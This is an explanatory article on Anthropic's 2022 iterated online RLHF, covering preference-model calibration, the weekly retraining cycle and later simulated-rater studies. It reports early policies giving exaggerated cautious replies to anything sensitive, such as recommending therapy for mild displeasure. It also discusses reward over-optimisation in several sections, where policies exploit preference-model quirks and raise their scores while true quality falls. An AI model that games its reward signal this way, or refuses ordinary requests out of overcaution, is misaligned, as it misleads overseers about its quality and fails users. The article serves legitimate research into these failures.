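# Iterated online RLHF and preference models on high-quality responses (Anthropic, 2022)

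## How the weekly training cycle worked and why it was tried

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) reported that Anthropic retrained its chat assistants about once a week on new human judgements of the latest versions. They also reported that crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistants to ones trained without the new data. They argued that the new judgements improved the assistants by making the scoring model used in training better at distinguishing between very good responses, but their evidence for this is mostly indirect.

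Anthropic called the procedure iterated online RLHF. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a way of training a language model when people can recognise a better answer but can't write down exactly what makes an answer good. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps: (1) train a language model that can follow a user's questions, (2) collect human preferences and train a second model to predict them, and (3) optimise the first model against the second model's scores. Developers now combine RLHF with several other kinds of training, but the 2022 work requires only these three steps.

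### Comparisons, preference models and policies

Crowdworkers provided the human feedback by comparing responses. A worker typed a message into Anthropic's chat interface, saw two responses and picked one, and the conversation continued from the chosen response. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons. On the helpfulness task, workers picked the more helpful and honest response. On the red-teaming task, they tried to provoke the assistant into something harmful and picked the more harmful response. Workers could also indicate how strongly they preferred their choice. The researchers dropped comparisons with the weakest preference and weighted the rest equally.

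These judgements are noisy. Anthropic mostly let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" meant, and in a sample that Bai and colleagues checked, Anthropic researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time.

A preference model (PM) is a language model that reads a conversation and a response and outputs a single number. Many later papers call it a reward model. Training pushes the number up for responses that people chose and down for responses they rejected, and the gap between two scores gives a predicted probability:

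P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(score B − score A))

Statisticians call this the Bradley-Terry model. As Lambert points out, only the differences between scores matter, so adding ten to every score leaves every prediction unchanged. A PM score of 3 therefore means nothing by itself, and before comparing two PMs, Anthropic's researchers had to subtract each PM's average score on a shared set of responses from its scores.

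If a PM gives response A a score of 1.5 and response B a score of 1.0, the formula predicts from the 0.5 gap that people will choose A 62% of the time. The prediction rises to 73% for a gap of 1 and 88% for a gap of 2. These gaps can also be converted to the Elo scale used in chess, where a player who leads by d points should win a fraction 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of games. Setting the two formulas equal shows that one PM point equals 400/ln 10, or about 174, Elo points. Bai and colleagues used Elo for crowdworkers' actual choices and PM scores for the PM's predictions, so readers can use the conversion to check the predictions against the choices.

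The policy is the language model that writes the responses. During reinforcement learning it receives a prompt and writes one response, the preference model (PM) scores that response, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Anthropic's main runs used 137,000 prompts from the comparison data and 369,000 generated by a language model. The reward was the PM score minus a penalty of 0.001 times the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's outputs have moved from those of the starting model. The divergence usually stayed below 100, so the penalty was usually less than a tenth of a PM point, and the researchers suspected it was unnecessary. The PM score was in effect the whole training signal, so if the PM overrated some kind of response, training would push the policy towards it.

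### Where the preference models fell short

The PMs did well on responses like those in their training data. Bai and colleagues found that PMs trained only on helpfulness data were very well calibrated, meaning that their predicted preference rates matched the rates at which people actually chose, while PMs trained on both helpfulness and red-teaming data were slightly under-confident. But reinforcement learning is meant to produce responses better than those in the training data, and two results suggested that the PMs were less reliable on those better responses.

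The researchers took pairs of responses that both scored above a threshold and measured how often the preference model picked the same response as the crowdworker. As they raised the threshold, accuracy fell. They gave three reasons. First, telling sophisticated responses apart may be harder and need a more capable model. Second, very good responses are rare, so the preference model has few to learn from. Third, two high-scoring responses tend to have similar scores, which makes them hard to rank.

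The third reason would cause some of this fall in accuracy even in a PM with nothing wrong with it. If two responses score 2.0 and 2.2, for example, a perfectly calibrated PM would pick the better one only 55% of the time. More data would clearly fix only the shortage of examples, and the paper does not separate the contributions of the three reasons. The researchers also cited their calibration plot as evidence that PMs become less calibrated at higher scores, but the plot groups pairs by the gap between their scores, not by how high the scores are, so it does not test the claim directly.

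The second result came from an experiment on robustness. The researchers split their human comparisons into two halves and trained a separate preference model (PM) on each. They then trained policies against one PM (the train PM) and used the other (the test PM) only to score the results. Both scores should rise if a policy is really improving, but the train PM's score should rise faster if the policy is picking up that PM's quirks. The two scores agreed closely at first, then diverged after the policy had trained on about 150,000 of its own responses during reinforcement learning, with the train PM giving the higher score. The researchers ran this for seven policy sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, first with the largest PM and then with a PM matched to each policy's size, and found that larger PMs were more robust.

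This is over-optimisation, which later researchers studied in much more detail with simulated raters. Bai and colleagues called their own experiment inconclusive because the two preference models (PMs) might share the same faults. That seems right, because both halves of the data came from the same crowdworkers judging the same assistants, and the test PM can't reveal an error that both PMs make. Real quality could therefore have stopped improving before the two scores separated. On the other hand, each PM was trained on only half the data, and these runs capped responses at 32 tokens, roughly two dozen words, so it would be a mistake to treat 150,000 training samples as a general limit.

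Earlier in the project, a lack of good examples had led many policies to give the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Red-teaming workers had always picked the more harmful response, so the data contained many examples of what to avoid but very little information about what an excellent reply to a harmful request looks like. The policies' harmlessness scores had already reached the upper tail of the scores in the comparison data, where the preference model could provide little further guidance.

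*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) later showed theoretically that, under simplifying assumptions, a scoring model's errors on the best responses harm the trained policy far more than its errors on other responses.

### The cycle

Anthropic's response was to have people judge the responses that its best policies were producing. Each round went as follows:

1. The researchers put their best current policies into the chat interface.
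2. Crowdworkers talked with them and chose between responses, as before.
3. The researchers mixed the new comparisons with all the old ones and trained new PMs on the combined data.
4. They trained new policies against the new PMs, then went back to the first step.

A policy trained to maximise a PM's score produces many responses that the PM rates highly, including some it rates too highly. If the PM overrates a mannerism, the policy will probably use it often, crowdworkers will see it and choose against it, and the next PM can learn to score it lower. This only works for faults that the workers notice. The researchers instructed workers that lying isn't helpful but did not expect them to do much fact-checking, and workers often preferred responses containing links that didn't work.

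Steps 3 and 4 started from scratch every time. Each new policy began from the context-distilled model, which the researchers had trained to behave as if it had received a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless answers. One week's policy therefore affected the next week's only through the comparisons people had made with it. The researchers did not try continually updating a single PM or a single policy instead.

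That is why they warned readers that their use of "online" was unusual. In the older sense, everything updates together. In the system described in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), the policy acts, humans compare clips of its behaviour and the reward model is trained on those comparisons, with all three processes running at once and feeding one another. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), from OpenAI, applied a similar arrangement to text, with humans labelling samples from an up-to-date policy, and reports problems with it. A bug in any one part broke the whole training process, and by the time quality checks caught a careless labeller, some of that person's labels might already have gone into the reward model. The paper recommends working in batches instead, which means collecting a batch of labels, training the reward model, freezing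 it, training the policy, and then collecting the next batch with the new policy. If necessary, the reward model can be retrained from scratch on all the labels collected so far.

Anthropic's weekly cycle is close to that recommendation. The OpenAI work also gave some reason to expect that newer data would help. On two summarisation datasets, labellers preferred a model trained with online labels to one trained on the same number of labels of the initial model's outputs, by 64% to 36% and by 65% to 35%. On simpler tasks, such as continuing a story in a cheerful style, the two methods did about equally well. But these comparisons were noisy. On one of the summarisation datasets, the model with 60,000 labels beat the model with 30,000 only 40% of the time.

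The term "online" has since come to be used more loosely. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls RLHF "offline" when it uses a fixed set of preferences and "online" when developers can keep collecting more during training. Anthropic's cycle is clearly online by that definition.

### Keeping the responses varied

Reinforcement learning tends to narrow the range of a policy's responses, and Bai and colleagues worried that this would make their data less varied too. When a policy gives two nearly identical answers to a question, a crowdworker's choice between them provides little information. They partly addressed this by deploying several policies at once, taken from different points within a training run and from different rounds of the cycle. This also let them measure progress, because they could use crowdworkers' choices between responses from different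 policies to compare the policies themselves.

Later work partly supports the worry that reinforcement learning narrows the range of a model's outputs. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) traced part of the narrowing to updates that make a model more confident in the words it already tends to produce. But *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) found that in two training sequences of the open Olmo 3 models, most of the loss of diversity came before the final reinforcement-learning stage. That stage used automatically checkable rewards, not human preferences.

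### The three datasets

Almost all of the responses came from models with 52 billion parameters, and the researchers sorted the comparisons by the kind of model that wrote the responses.

| Dataset | Source of the responses | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base | Context-distilled model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| RS | Context-distilled model with rejection sampling | 52,000 | 2,000 |
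| Online | Successive RLHF policies | 22,000 | None |

Rejection sampling (RS) is a simpler way to get better responses from an existing model. The system draws several responses, usually 16 here, and shows the worker only the one scored highest by a preference model trained on the base data. The base and RS sets together make up what the researchers called the static data, about 140,000 comparisons, which they split in half for the robustness experiment.

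The online set is small by comparison. Anthropic gathered it over about five weeks, at a rate of about 4,400 comparisons, or around 1,100 conversations, a week. It contains no red-teaming data, so the weekly cycle added only helpfulness data. The pool of crowdworkers also changed during the project, and Bai and colleagues thought its quality had probably improved. The online comparisons may therefore differ from the earlier ones in both the workers who made them and the models being compared.

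### The hypothesis

The researchers attributed the preference models' (PMs') weakness at high scores to a lack of data there. They hypothesized that the newest policy would help them collect comparisons at the upper end of the PM's score range, which "should improve PM calibration at high scores" in later rounds. Better-calibrated PMs should then make it possible to train better policies, which would supply better responses for the next round.

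Each step could fail separately. A policy might produce responses that score highly without being good, crowdworkers might fail to tell two excellent responses apart, or the policies might improve for reasons unrelated to calibration. The 2022 tests bear most directly on the last step, since crowdworkers did prefer the new policies. They are much less direct evidence for the middle step, the claim about calibration.

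## What Anthropic measured in 2022

The weekly cycle depended first on the newest policies writing responses near the top of the preference model's (PM's) range. Bai and colleagues checked this by using their final online PM to score held-out helpfulness responses from the base, RS and online sets. RS responses tended to score higher than base responses, and online responses higher still. Both sets had far more responses in the upper tail than the base set.

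The PM wasn't an independent measure of response quality, though. The researchers had trained it on all three sets. They had also trained the policies that wrote the online responses against earlier PMs, which were trained on much of the same data. A mistake shared by these PMs would raise the scores of online responses without making them better. The RS scores have a similar problem, since the researchers had chosen those responses for their high scores from an early PM.

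Anthropic hired professional writers to compose ideal conversations, then had two online assistants answer the same prompts. The preference model (PM) typically scored the assistants' responses above the writers'. Crowdworkers preferred the assistant trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness to the writers only 56% of the time, and the helpfulness-only assistant 51% of the time. The researchers thought the PM's preference might largely reflect the assistants overfitting to it. Iterated online training did supply more comparisons between high-quality responses, where the PM had few, but the PM's scores are a poor measure of how much the responses improved.

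### Accuracy on better responses

Under the hypothesis, these comparisons would then make the PM better at evaluating top responses. Bai and colleagues reported how often the final PM agreed with crowdworkers on held-out comparisons from each set. *CLHA* (2024), a paper about a different training method, lists the sizes of the test sets that Anthropic released, which can be used to estimate the sampling error in each figure.

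| Test set | Final PM's accuracy | Released helpfulness test comparisons | Approximate 95% range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base | 74% | 2,354 | 72–76% |
| RS | 70% | 2,749 | 68–72% |
| Online | 67% | 1,137 | 64–70% |

These ranges assume that Anthropic tested the PM on the same helpfulness comparisons it released. They are probably a little too narrow, because several comparisons come from each conversation and so aren't independent. The seven-point drop from base to online is too large to be due to chance, but the three-point drop from RS to online might be.

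Bai and colleagues concluded that the better responses were becoming harder to tell apart. That seems right, although the sets differed in more than quality. The preference model had less than half as many online comparisons to learn from as rejection-sampling comparisons. In the paper's fit to the helpfulness data, accuracy rises by about one percentage point each time the dataset doubles, so having fewer online comparisons might explain about a point of the drop in accuracy. The researchers also suggested that workers who had done the task many times may have moved towards more esoteric conversations.

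The falling accuracy made the researchers optimistic that online training would outperform rejection sampling in the long run. This assumes that the PM gets the hard comparisons wrong because it has seen too few of them. If crowdworkers' choices between two excellent responses are nearly random, collecting more of them won't help much.

The three accuracies don't show whether online data improved the PM, because they come from one PM on three different tests. Testing for improvement would require training one PM without online data and another on the same amount of data with online comparisons included, then comparing their accuracy on the online test set. The paper's text doesn't report this comparison. The researchers seem to have had the PMs they needed, because they trained such a pair for an experiment on policies, described below, but they reported only how the policies performed.

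Nobody else appears to have run this test either, even though the released data is already divided into base, RS and online parts. Most researchers have merged the parts or used only one.

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, came closest to testing Anthropic's hypothesis, using different data. They trained PMs on UltraFeedback, a set of chat responses with preference labels from GPT-4, then tested them on responses from two newer models, again with GPT-4 as the judge. They compared these ordinary PMs with the scores implicit in a policy trained by direct preference optimisation, which trains on comparisons without a separate PM. The implicit scores were less accurate on the newer models' responses. A policy trained further with the ordinary PM reached a 13.9% win rate against GPT-4, compared with 11.1% for one trained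 further with the implicit scores. This supports the last step of Anthropic's hypothesis, that a PM that is more accurate on new responses produces a better policy. But Lin and colleagues didn't retrain a PM on the newer responses, so they didn't test whether fresh data helps.

In *West-of-N*, Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024) found some evidence that it does. They trained PMs on half of a dataset, then had a policy write 64 responses to each further prompt. They added the responses that an initial PM ranked best and worst to the training data as a new comparison. Across three datasets, including Anthropic's, this raised accuracy on held-out comparisons by up to about 2.3%, compared with about 1% from doubling the training data. Responses from the policy being trained therefore seem to be unusually useful training data. However, a best-and-worst pair is about the easiest kind to judge,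 and the test comparisons came from the original datasets, so the gain may not carry over to choices between two excellent responses.

Accuracy on ordinary comparisons is also a poor guide to how a PM judges the responses it scores highest. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 PMs at each of three sizes on half of Anthropic's base helpfulness data, changing only the random seeds. PMs of the same size were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons, with averages between 66.7% and 69.2% depending on size and standard deviations below one point. Yet when two PMs with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time. Some of these disagreements were probably near-ties, but a PM's accuracy on base data could still stay the same while it became much better or much worse at picking the best response,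 which is why the missing test on online data matters.

### Crowdworkers' choices between assistants

The evidence that the policies improved is more direct. When the two responses in the chat interface came from different models, Bai and colleagues counted a win for the model whose response the crowdworker chose, and fitted Elo scores to these wins. Workers clearly preferred the online assistants to RLHF assistants trained on the static data, although the text gives no figure for the size of this preference.

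But the online assistants had other advantages. Their training data was about 20% larger, and their PM's context during training was 2,048 tokens instead of 1,024. The reinforcement-learning algorithm also reused each sampled response four times instead of once, which typically makes training more stable, and halved the learning rate every 100,000 samples. The extra data probably mattered least, since the paper's fit implies that a 20% larger dataset adds only about 0.3 points to PM accuracy.

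In a controlled experiment, the researchers trained one policy using about 44,000 base comparisons and another using the same total, with about 15,000 each from the base, RS and online sets. Both policies had 52 billion parameters and were trained with the same settings, using only helpfulness data. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the mixture.

This result is the paper's best evidence that the newer comparisons were more useful than the old ones. Both runs used the same amount of data and the same training settings, so neither can explain the difference. But the researchers describe only one run of each kind. They estimated the errors in their Elo scores from the crowdworkers' choices, and those errors don't include variation between repeated training runs.

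It's also unclear how much of the improvement came from the weekly cycle. Half of the data that replaced base comparisons was RS data, which Anthropic could collect with the original context-distilled model and an early PM, without training any RLHF policies. A third run on base and RS data alone would have shown what the online comparisons added, but the paper doesn't report one. RS data may have produced most of the gain, and the mixture may also have done better partly because its responses came from more varied models.

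Even if the online data caused most of the improvement, the experiment doesn't show that Anthropic needed to update its models every week. A single large batch collected with one good RLHF policy might have been just as useful.

The two policies were also trained on different prompts, according to a footnote in the paper, because each run took some of its prompts from its own comparisons. A prompt is the whole conversation so far, so prompts from the online set contain earlier replies written by RLHF policies, while those from the base set contain replies written by the context-distilled model. When crowdworkers later compared the two policies, those policies had written all the earlier replies themselves. The policy trained on the mixture may have won partly because its training prompts were more like these conversations, even if its PM was no more accurate.

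Bai and colleagues warned of another complication, which is that the crowdworkers' quality probably improved over time. Better choices in the later data would improve a preference model (PM) no matter which model wrote the responses. The people who made the later comparisons were also probably more similar to the people who judged the final policies, which would favour a PM trained on their choices.

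In a better experiment, the same workers would have spent the same weeks comparing responses drawn at random from old and new policies. The researchers could then have trained on equal amounts of data from each. This would have removed the effect of changes in the workforce and shown more clearly what the newer responses contributed.

### Predicted and actual preferences

Online data did not fix the PM's problems at high scores, because the final PM still failed to predict how strongly people would prefer one policy to another. Bai and colleagues saved snapshots of the online policies during training, converted their PM scores to Elo, and compared the results with Elo scores from crowdworkers' choices. The policies improved on both measures, but the PM significantly overestimated the improvement. They gave three reasons for the overestimate.

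One difference between the two evaluations was how much of each conversation a snapshot wrote. During training, the researchers scored each snapshot on held-out prompts, where it wrote only the last response in a conversation that other models had begun. In the crowdworker tests, the snapshots being compared wrote every response.

Gaps between PM scores also may not add up. Suppose the PM scores policy A two points above policy B, and B two points above policy C. Each gap predicts an 88% win rate, and both predictions could be correct. Adding the gaps puts A four points above C, which predicts that people will choose A 98% of the time. But if workers click at random in one comparison out of ten, A can't win more than 95% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of only about 2.9 points.

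The remaining reason was that the preference model might overrate the responses of policies trained against it, a problem the online data was meant to address.

To separate these explanations, the researchers scored the snapshots again using the crowdworkers' actual conversations. This removed a significant part of the discrepancy, which means much of the apparent failure came from the change in conversations. They then ignored the size of the PM's scores and calculated Elo scores only from which response it ranked higher in each comparison. That made little difference, so the remaining discrepancy was between the PM's rankings and the crowdworkers' choices.

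The PM overrating its policies does not explain all of that remaining discrepancy, because Elo gaps calculated from a PM's choices will be too wide even if the PM is perfectly calibrated. Suppose the PM scores one snapshot 0.5 points above another in every comparison. If we count only the PM's choices, the first snapshot wins 100% of the time, but a 0.5-point gap means that people should choose it only 62% of the time. In practice the size of the gap varies, which makes the effect smaller but does not remove it.

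The large effect of changing the conversations contrasts with a result in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023). When a PM was tested on summaries, machine-translating the prompts reduced its accuracy only from 72.3% to 70.3%, while translating the responses reduced it to 65.7%. However, Anthropic's researchers measured average scores, not accuracy, and in their experiment the earlier turns and the final responses changed together.

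The researchers describe this diagnosis only for the final online policies. The PM therefore still overestimated improvement after five weeks of online data, but the results don't show whether a PM trained without that data would have overestimated it more.

### What the choices represent

Crowdworkers provided both the training data and the final evaluation of the assistants, so the results depend on the quality of their choices. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers on 63% of about 320 comparisons from the static test set, with a margin of error of roughly five points. The largest PM agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. Bai and colleagues suspected that the sample was unrepresentative, because the PM was several points less accurate on it than on the full test set.

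A later analysis of the released data, *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), also found a lot of noise. The researchers trained ten PMs on the data and averaged their scores. In about 25% of the training pairs, the response the crowdworker had rejected got the higher average score, even though the PMs had trained on those choices. The researchers then asked GPT-4 to judge the validation pairs. It agreed with the crowdworkers on 96% of the 500 pairs where the PMs most strongly supported the crowdworkers' choice, but on only 16% of the 500 where the PMs most strongly opposed it. GPT-4 may share some of the PMs' biases, but many of the original labels are probably wrong. Separate figures for the base, RS and online data could have helped to show whether the later choices really were more reliable, but Wang and colleagues don't give them.

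Random mistakes would make one assistant's advantage look smaller and wouldn't normally produce a clear preference for the online assistants, but a taste shared by the workers could. When Anthropic first reviewed its workers, roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of the data, and the company kept working with a selected group throughout the project. If these workers liked confident answers or a particular format, the PMs would learn to reward those traits, the policies would produce more of them, and the same pool of workers would then prefer those policies. The experiments show that the newer data produced assistants that these workers preferred, which isn't quite the same as showing that the assistants were more helpful to people in general.

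The evidence for the weekly cycle also covers only helpfulness, since the online set contains no red-teaming comparisons. During the final online run, Bai and colleagues checked how often the policy assigned a higher average log-probability to the better of two responses. The policy did not seem to improve on the harmlessness comparisons, and they suspected this was because they had trained it on a large proportion of helpfulness prompts.

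Adding only helpfulness data could also have affected how the PM judged harmful requests. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (Tanwar and Atanasova, 2026) found that PMs trained on both parts of Anthropic's released data often did worse than PMs trained on one part. On harmlessness tasks, the mixed PMs correctly judged, on average, only 62% of the cases that at least one specialised PM judged correctly. Those PMs were much smaller than Anthropic's largest, and Bai and colleagues found that the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness shrinks as PMs grow. Anthropic's online data reduced the red-teaming share of all comparisons from about 31% to 27%, but the text of Anthropic's paper doesn't report the PM's accuracy on red-teaming comparisons before and after this change.

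## Theory and experiments with simulated raters

The tests missing from the 2022 paper would be expensive to run with people, because crowdworkers would have to label new comparisons for every round and every repeated run. Many researchers have instead replaced human raters with a gold model, a large preference model (PM) whose scores they treat as the true quality of a response. The gold model picks the better response in each pair, a smaller PM learns from those choices, and a policy trains against the smaller PM. These labels are cheap, and researchers can check at any point whether the policy's gold-model score has improved.

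A gold model also avoids the main weakness of Anthropic's robustness experiment, in which the two PMs could share the same faults. In a simulation, the gold score is correct by definition, so comparing the smaller PM's scores with it reveals every fault in the smaller PM.

In Atari games, the game's own score can play the same role. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, reproduced an example from earlier experiments in which researchers froze a fully trained PM and trained a new agent against it from scratch. The agent's PM score kept rising while its game score collapsed. Leike and colleagues argued that if people keep giving feedback during training, they can spot this kind of exploit and correct the PM. Anthropic's cycle relies on the same idea. The Atari example shows that a frozen PM can fail badly, but it doesn't measure how much fresh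 feedback would help.

### A formula for repeated rounds

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, provided a way to estimate this. They used a gold model with 6 billion parameters to label comparisons, trained PMs of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the labels, and then trained policies against those PMs. The gold score typically rose at first and later fell. For reinforcement learning, they found that this formula fitted the gold score well:

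R = d(α − β log d)

Here R is the gain in gold score over the starting policy, and d is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting policy. α and β depend on the PM. Roughly, α describes how fast the gold score rises with d, and β describes how strongly over-optimisation lowers it. Larger PMs had a smaller β, while α hardly changed.

The gold score R peaks at the distance d where its slope, α − β log d − β, is zero. Substituting this back into the formula gives a peak score of βd. At about 2.7 times that distance, R falls back to zero and all the policy's improvement is gone.

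Now suppose that a developer covers the same total distance in k shorter rounds, with fresh comparisons and a new PM for each. Gao and colleagues assumed that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. Each round then covers a distance of d/k, and the total gain is:

R = k × (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Splitting the training into k rounds therefore adds βd log k to the gold score. Going from one round to five adds 1.61βd, but going from five to ten adds only 0.69βd. At the distance where a single round's score would peak, that score is βd, so five rounds would score 2.61 times as much and ten rounds 3.30 times as much.

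The extra rounds don't reduce the errors reflected in α. Gao and colleagues think these errors behave like random noise. If a PM's score is true quality plus noise, the highest-scoring responses will always include some that scored well by luck. They attribute β mostly to the PM failing on responses unlike those in its training data, which is the problem Anthropic hoped to fix. Since larger PMs have a smaller β, the formula also implies they gain less from extra rounds over the same distance.

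The formula can't hold for unlimited rounds. Because log k keeps growing, the formula implies that a developer could reach any gold score by cutting the same distance into enough pieces. This follows from the curve's infinite slope at d = 0, where Gao and colleagues doubted that it was accurate. They expected the result to fail beyond some number of rounds, and left experiments with repeated rounds to future work. It's also unclear whether α and β would stay constant, because later PMs have to judge better responses, and Anthropic's PM was less accurate on its online comparisons than on its older ones.

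A bigger problem with applying the formula to Anthropic's cycle is its assumption that distances add up. This makes sense if each round continues training the previous round's policy, because KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of reinforcement learning steps, so its square root grows roughly linearly. But Anthropic restarted every policy from the context-distilled model. The final policy covered the whole distance in one run against one PM, so k was 1 and the log k term was zero. Any benefit from earlier rounds had to come from newer data improving α or β, which the calculation holds fixed. The log k formula and the diminishing returns it implies therefore don't apply to the 2022 method.

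### Four rounds with a gold model

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran repeated rounds of RLHF, which Gao and colleagues had not done. They used a policy with 410 million parameters, PMs with 70 million and 160 million, and a gold model with 7 billion. In each of four rounds, the latest policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, the gold model labelled the pairs, and the researchers trained a new PM. They then trained a policy against it for 6,000 steps. They ran most versions with eight random seeds and one with four, whereas Anthropic's matched experiment had a single run of each kind.

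They tried three ways of choosing the PM's training data, restarting the policy from its original starting point each time, as Anthropic did.

| Training data for the fourth PM | Approximate number of comparisons | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All four rounds pooled | 4,000 | Highest gold scores |
| Equal-sized sample from all four rounds | 1,000 | Better than a single round, and slightly better than the latest round alone |
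| Latest round only | 1,000 | Better than a single round |

Pooling all the data worked best, and Anthropic did the same. But the pooled preference model had four times as much data as the first-round model, and Gao and colleagues had found that more data reduces over-optimisation even when all of it comes from the starting policy. So this result doesn't show that newer responses are better training data.

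The equal-sized sample does provide evidence for this. It is also the version closest to Anthropic's matched experiment, which kept the number of comparisons fixed too. By the fourth round, about three-quarters of the sample came from RLHF policies and the rest from the starting policy. The number of comparisons, the rater and the policy's starting point were the same as in the first round, so the improvement must have come from the newer responses. Rejection sampling or a change in the raters could have contributed in Anthropic's experiment, but not here. The success of the latest-round data also suggests that the gain doesn't require mixing responses from different policies.

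Wolf and colleagues also found some direct evidence for the middle step of Anthropic's hypothesis, that fresh data makes PMs better at judging the new policies' responses. As the rounds went on, the PM's average scores moved closer to the gold model's, with both the equal-sized samples and the pooled data. However, agreement on average scores doesn't show that a PM can pick the better of two excellent responses. When the researchers compared the whole distribution of scores, the mismatch grew again in every round once policies had moved far from their starting point, and it grew fastest in the first round.

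The gains flattened after about three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained in every version. The researchers also tried combining the PMs from all the rounds by averaging either their scores or their weights. With the smaller PMs, this did about as well as using only the newest one. With the larger PMs, averaging the scores did almost as well as pooling the data by the fourth round.

Restarting the policy each round mattered a lot. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the previous policy and used equal-sized samples, the policy over-optimised in the second round and never recovered, with an average gold score at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Restarted policies trained on the same kind of sample improved every round. The continued policy's responses had become less varied, which gave later rounds less to learn from. Policies that started each round partway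 between the previous round's starting point and its final policy improved steadily but didn't catch up with the restarted ones.

Continuing from the last policy is the version closest to Gao and colleagues' assumption about distance, so its failure is evidence against relying on the log k formula. But it isn't a very fair test, because the formula is based on dividing a fixed distance into short rounds, while Wolf and colleagues ran 6,000 steps in every round, which was enough to over-optimise. Continuing might have worked much better if they had stopped each round earlier.

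It's hard to know how far these results apply to Anthropic's much larger models. Wolf and colleagues trained each first-round PM on only 1,000 comparisons, and in Gao and colleagues' experiments, PMs of every size did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000. The two groups trained their PMs differently, so this threshold may not apply exactly, but 1,000 comparisons is still very little data. Anthropic's matched experiment used about 44,000. Much of the benefit in the simulation also came from avoiding a collapse that began at a KL divergence of around 200, while Anthropic's policies usually stayed below 100.

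### A larger comparison of collection methods

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested four methods in a simulation with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma policy. Their simulated rater was a PM based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices. They collected one comparison for each of 200,000 training prompts, in batches of 64.

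| Method | Source of the responses | When the PM and policy change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Offline | Starting policy | Once, after all the comparisons |
| Periodic | Most recent policy | Every 400 batches, with both models retrained from their starting points |
| Online | Current policy | A little after every batch |
| Uncertainty-guided | Current policy, choosing pairs whose outcome the PM is least sure about | A little after every batch |

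The periodic method is closest to Anthropic's cycle, because it trains each new PM on all the comparisons so far and then restarts the policy. But 400 batches contain 25,600 comparisons, more than Anthropic's entire online dataset of 22,000, and Anthropic updated its models after far fewer comparisons.

Asghari and colleagues found that all three alternatives did much better than offline training. They compared the methods after equal numbers of choices from the same simulated rater, so neither extra data nor a change in the rater can explain the improvement. This is good evidence that periodic collection helps at a more realistic scale, although the researchers tuned each method by trial and error, which may explain some of the differences. They plotted the periodic method's win rate but did not state the size of its advantage.

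The paper's best-known result is that the uncertainty-guided method, with fewer than 20,000 choices, matched offline training with 200,000. To select each comparison, the method drew 16 responses from the policy and used 100 small networks attached to the PM to predict which response the rater would choose in each possible pair. It then asked the rater about the pair on which those predictions varied most. This result does not show how well Anthropic's method works. After 20,000 choices, the periodic method had not yet reached its first update, so it was still just offline training.

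Asghari and colleagues also projected that a million choices with the uncertainty-guided method would match a billion with offline training. They got this figure by extending the offline curve to 5,000 times as much data as they had tested. The extrapolation is interesting but shouldn't be relied on much.

Asghari and colleagues say that periodic training improves as updates become more frequent, but that retraining both models each time takes a lot of compute. Their online method makes small adjustments to the models instead. In earlier methods of this kind, performance collapsed after some number of batches. Asghari and colleagues prevented the collapse by adding a small positive constant to the training signal for every response. More frequent updates can therefore help, but training may not remain stable if a developer only speeds up the cycle.

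### Why newer responses can be more informative

In theory, fresh data helps because no fixed dataset can cover every response that a better policy might write. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023) argue in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* that a PM may be badly wrong about responses missing from its data, and that comparing responses from intermediate policies helps to fill the gaps that matter. In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) calculated how large the benefit could be for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate PM. In the worst case, reaching an error of ε with data from the starting policy takes about C/ε² comparisons, where C is larger when a policy's responses are less representative of the ideal policy's. If the developer collects large enough batches from each new policy,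 it takes about C log(1/ε), because every update makes the next batch more informative. Reaching an error of 0.01 would then take 100 times as many comparisons as reaching 0.1 with data from the starting policy, but only twice as many with data from updated policies. The proof assumes a simple family of policies and a rater who follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly.

The advantage of online data is less clear if the goal is only to identify the best response. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, proved that under strong assumptions, the total loss from choosing wrong responses stays bounded however long online training continues. But under the same assumptions, the expected loss from offline training falls exponentially with the number of comparisons, so the result doesn't show that online training is better. Offline learning could still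 be very slow in practice if the starting policy rarely writes the best responses. Kang also assumes that the best response is better than every alternative by at least a fixed margin. This assumption fits Anthropic's problem poorly, because Anthropic needed to tell apart responses of very similar quality.

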